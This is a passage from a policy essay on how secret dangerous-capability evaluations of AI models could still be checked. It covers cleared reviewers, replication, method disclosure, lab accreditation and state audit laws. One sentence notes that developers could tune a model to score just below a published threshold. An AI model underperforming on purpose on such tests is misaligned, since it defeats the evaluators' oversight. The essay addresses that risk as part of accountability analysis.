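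The government also cited the draft executive order as the record covering the system's legal authority. As long as that draft stays secret, outsiders can't check the legal reasoning. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November.

### Reviewing a secret test

Governments have good reasons to classify parts of a dangerous-capability evaluation. A realistic cyber test may reveal a flaw that nobody has fixed, or show which foreign techniques American intelligence knows about. A biology test may contain the information it is meant to keep from terrorists. Developers could also train on published questions, or tune a model to score just below a published threshold.

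These reasons for secrecy cover the questions, the answers and perhaps the exact threshold. They are much weaker grounds for withholding the kinds of capability tested, the number of runs, the grading rules or the name of the official who decides, or for denying the company a right to reply. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its American wind farms on security grounds. The appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The case involved property the company already owned, so it doesn't automatically protect a developer with an unreleased model, but it shows that some procedural fairness is possible in a security case.

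Governments could keep the sensitive parts secret and still let someone check them:

- Reviewers with security clearances could read the full record. Bid protests already use a similar arrangement for trade secrets, in which approved outside lawyers see a rival's documents but can't show them to their own client. A cleared reviewer might find a mistake but be unable to explain it to the company, which limits the company's reply.
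- A second laboratory could run the secret test again and report only its conclusion. This would catch errors in running or scoring the test, but not a flaw in the questions themselves.
- The evaluators could publish the method and hold back the questions. Scale AI did this with DualChem, describing the number and subjects of its chemistry questions. It also gave FedScoop a rough example, about how to synthesise a protein.

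McCaslin and colleagues suggest something similar for developers' own reports. A developer would leave dangerous details out of the report, give them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. The body would have to state what it checked, because "We reviewed the evaluation" could mean that its staff reran every task or only read a summary.

The choice of trusted partners needs less secrecy than the tests do. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, then publish selection criteria based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or a small software firm could then see whether it qualified, while the list of chosen partners would stay private.

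### Who can vouch for a result

A company that challenges a result will often criticize the laboratory that produced it. Laboratories in other industries prepare for this by getting accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. For accreditation, an outside body assesses the laboratory's staff, methods and impartiality.

Much of the standard would suit AI evaluations. An accredited laboratory must keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat a test under conditions as close as possible to the original. It must evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements and check that any non-standard method suits its intended use. If it declares that something passes or fails a requirement, it needs a rule for how uncertainty affects the verdict. Giving models near a threshold the "unresolved" verdict would be one such rule.

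Laboratories are accredited only for particular kinds of test. NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program already accredits laboratories that test cryptographic products, and these laboratories can rely on detailed published requirements. But dangerous-capability evaluations have few settled methods that an inspector could check a laboratory against. Accreditation could sensibly start with the more standardised tests, such as benchmarks and cyber ranges, and leave expert judgements about weapons for later. An accredited laboratory could still competently run a test that was irrelevant to the licensing, export or procurement decision.

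Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of AI companies. An audit can establish whether a developer keeps proper records and follows its own procedures, which don't change much from month to month. It is less useful for checking a particular result, because a developer may release several models between audits.

The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Buyers could use the register to check who an auditor is, and it may discourage the worst behaviour, but enrolling is much easier than passing a technical inspection. An agency relying on a registered auditor's report would still have to ask whether the auditor had read the logs and who had paid for the work.
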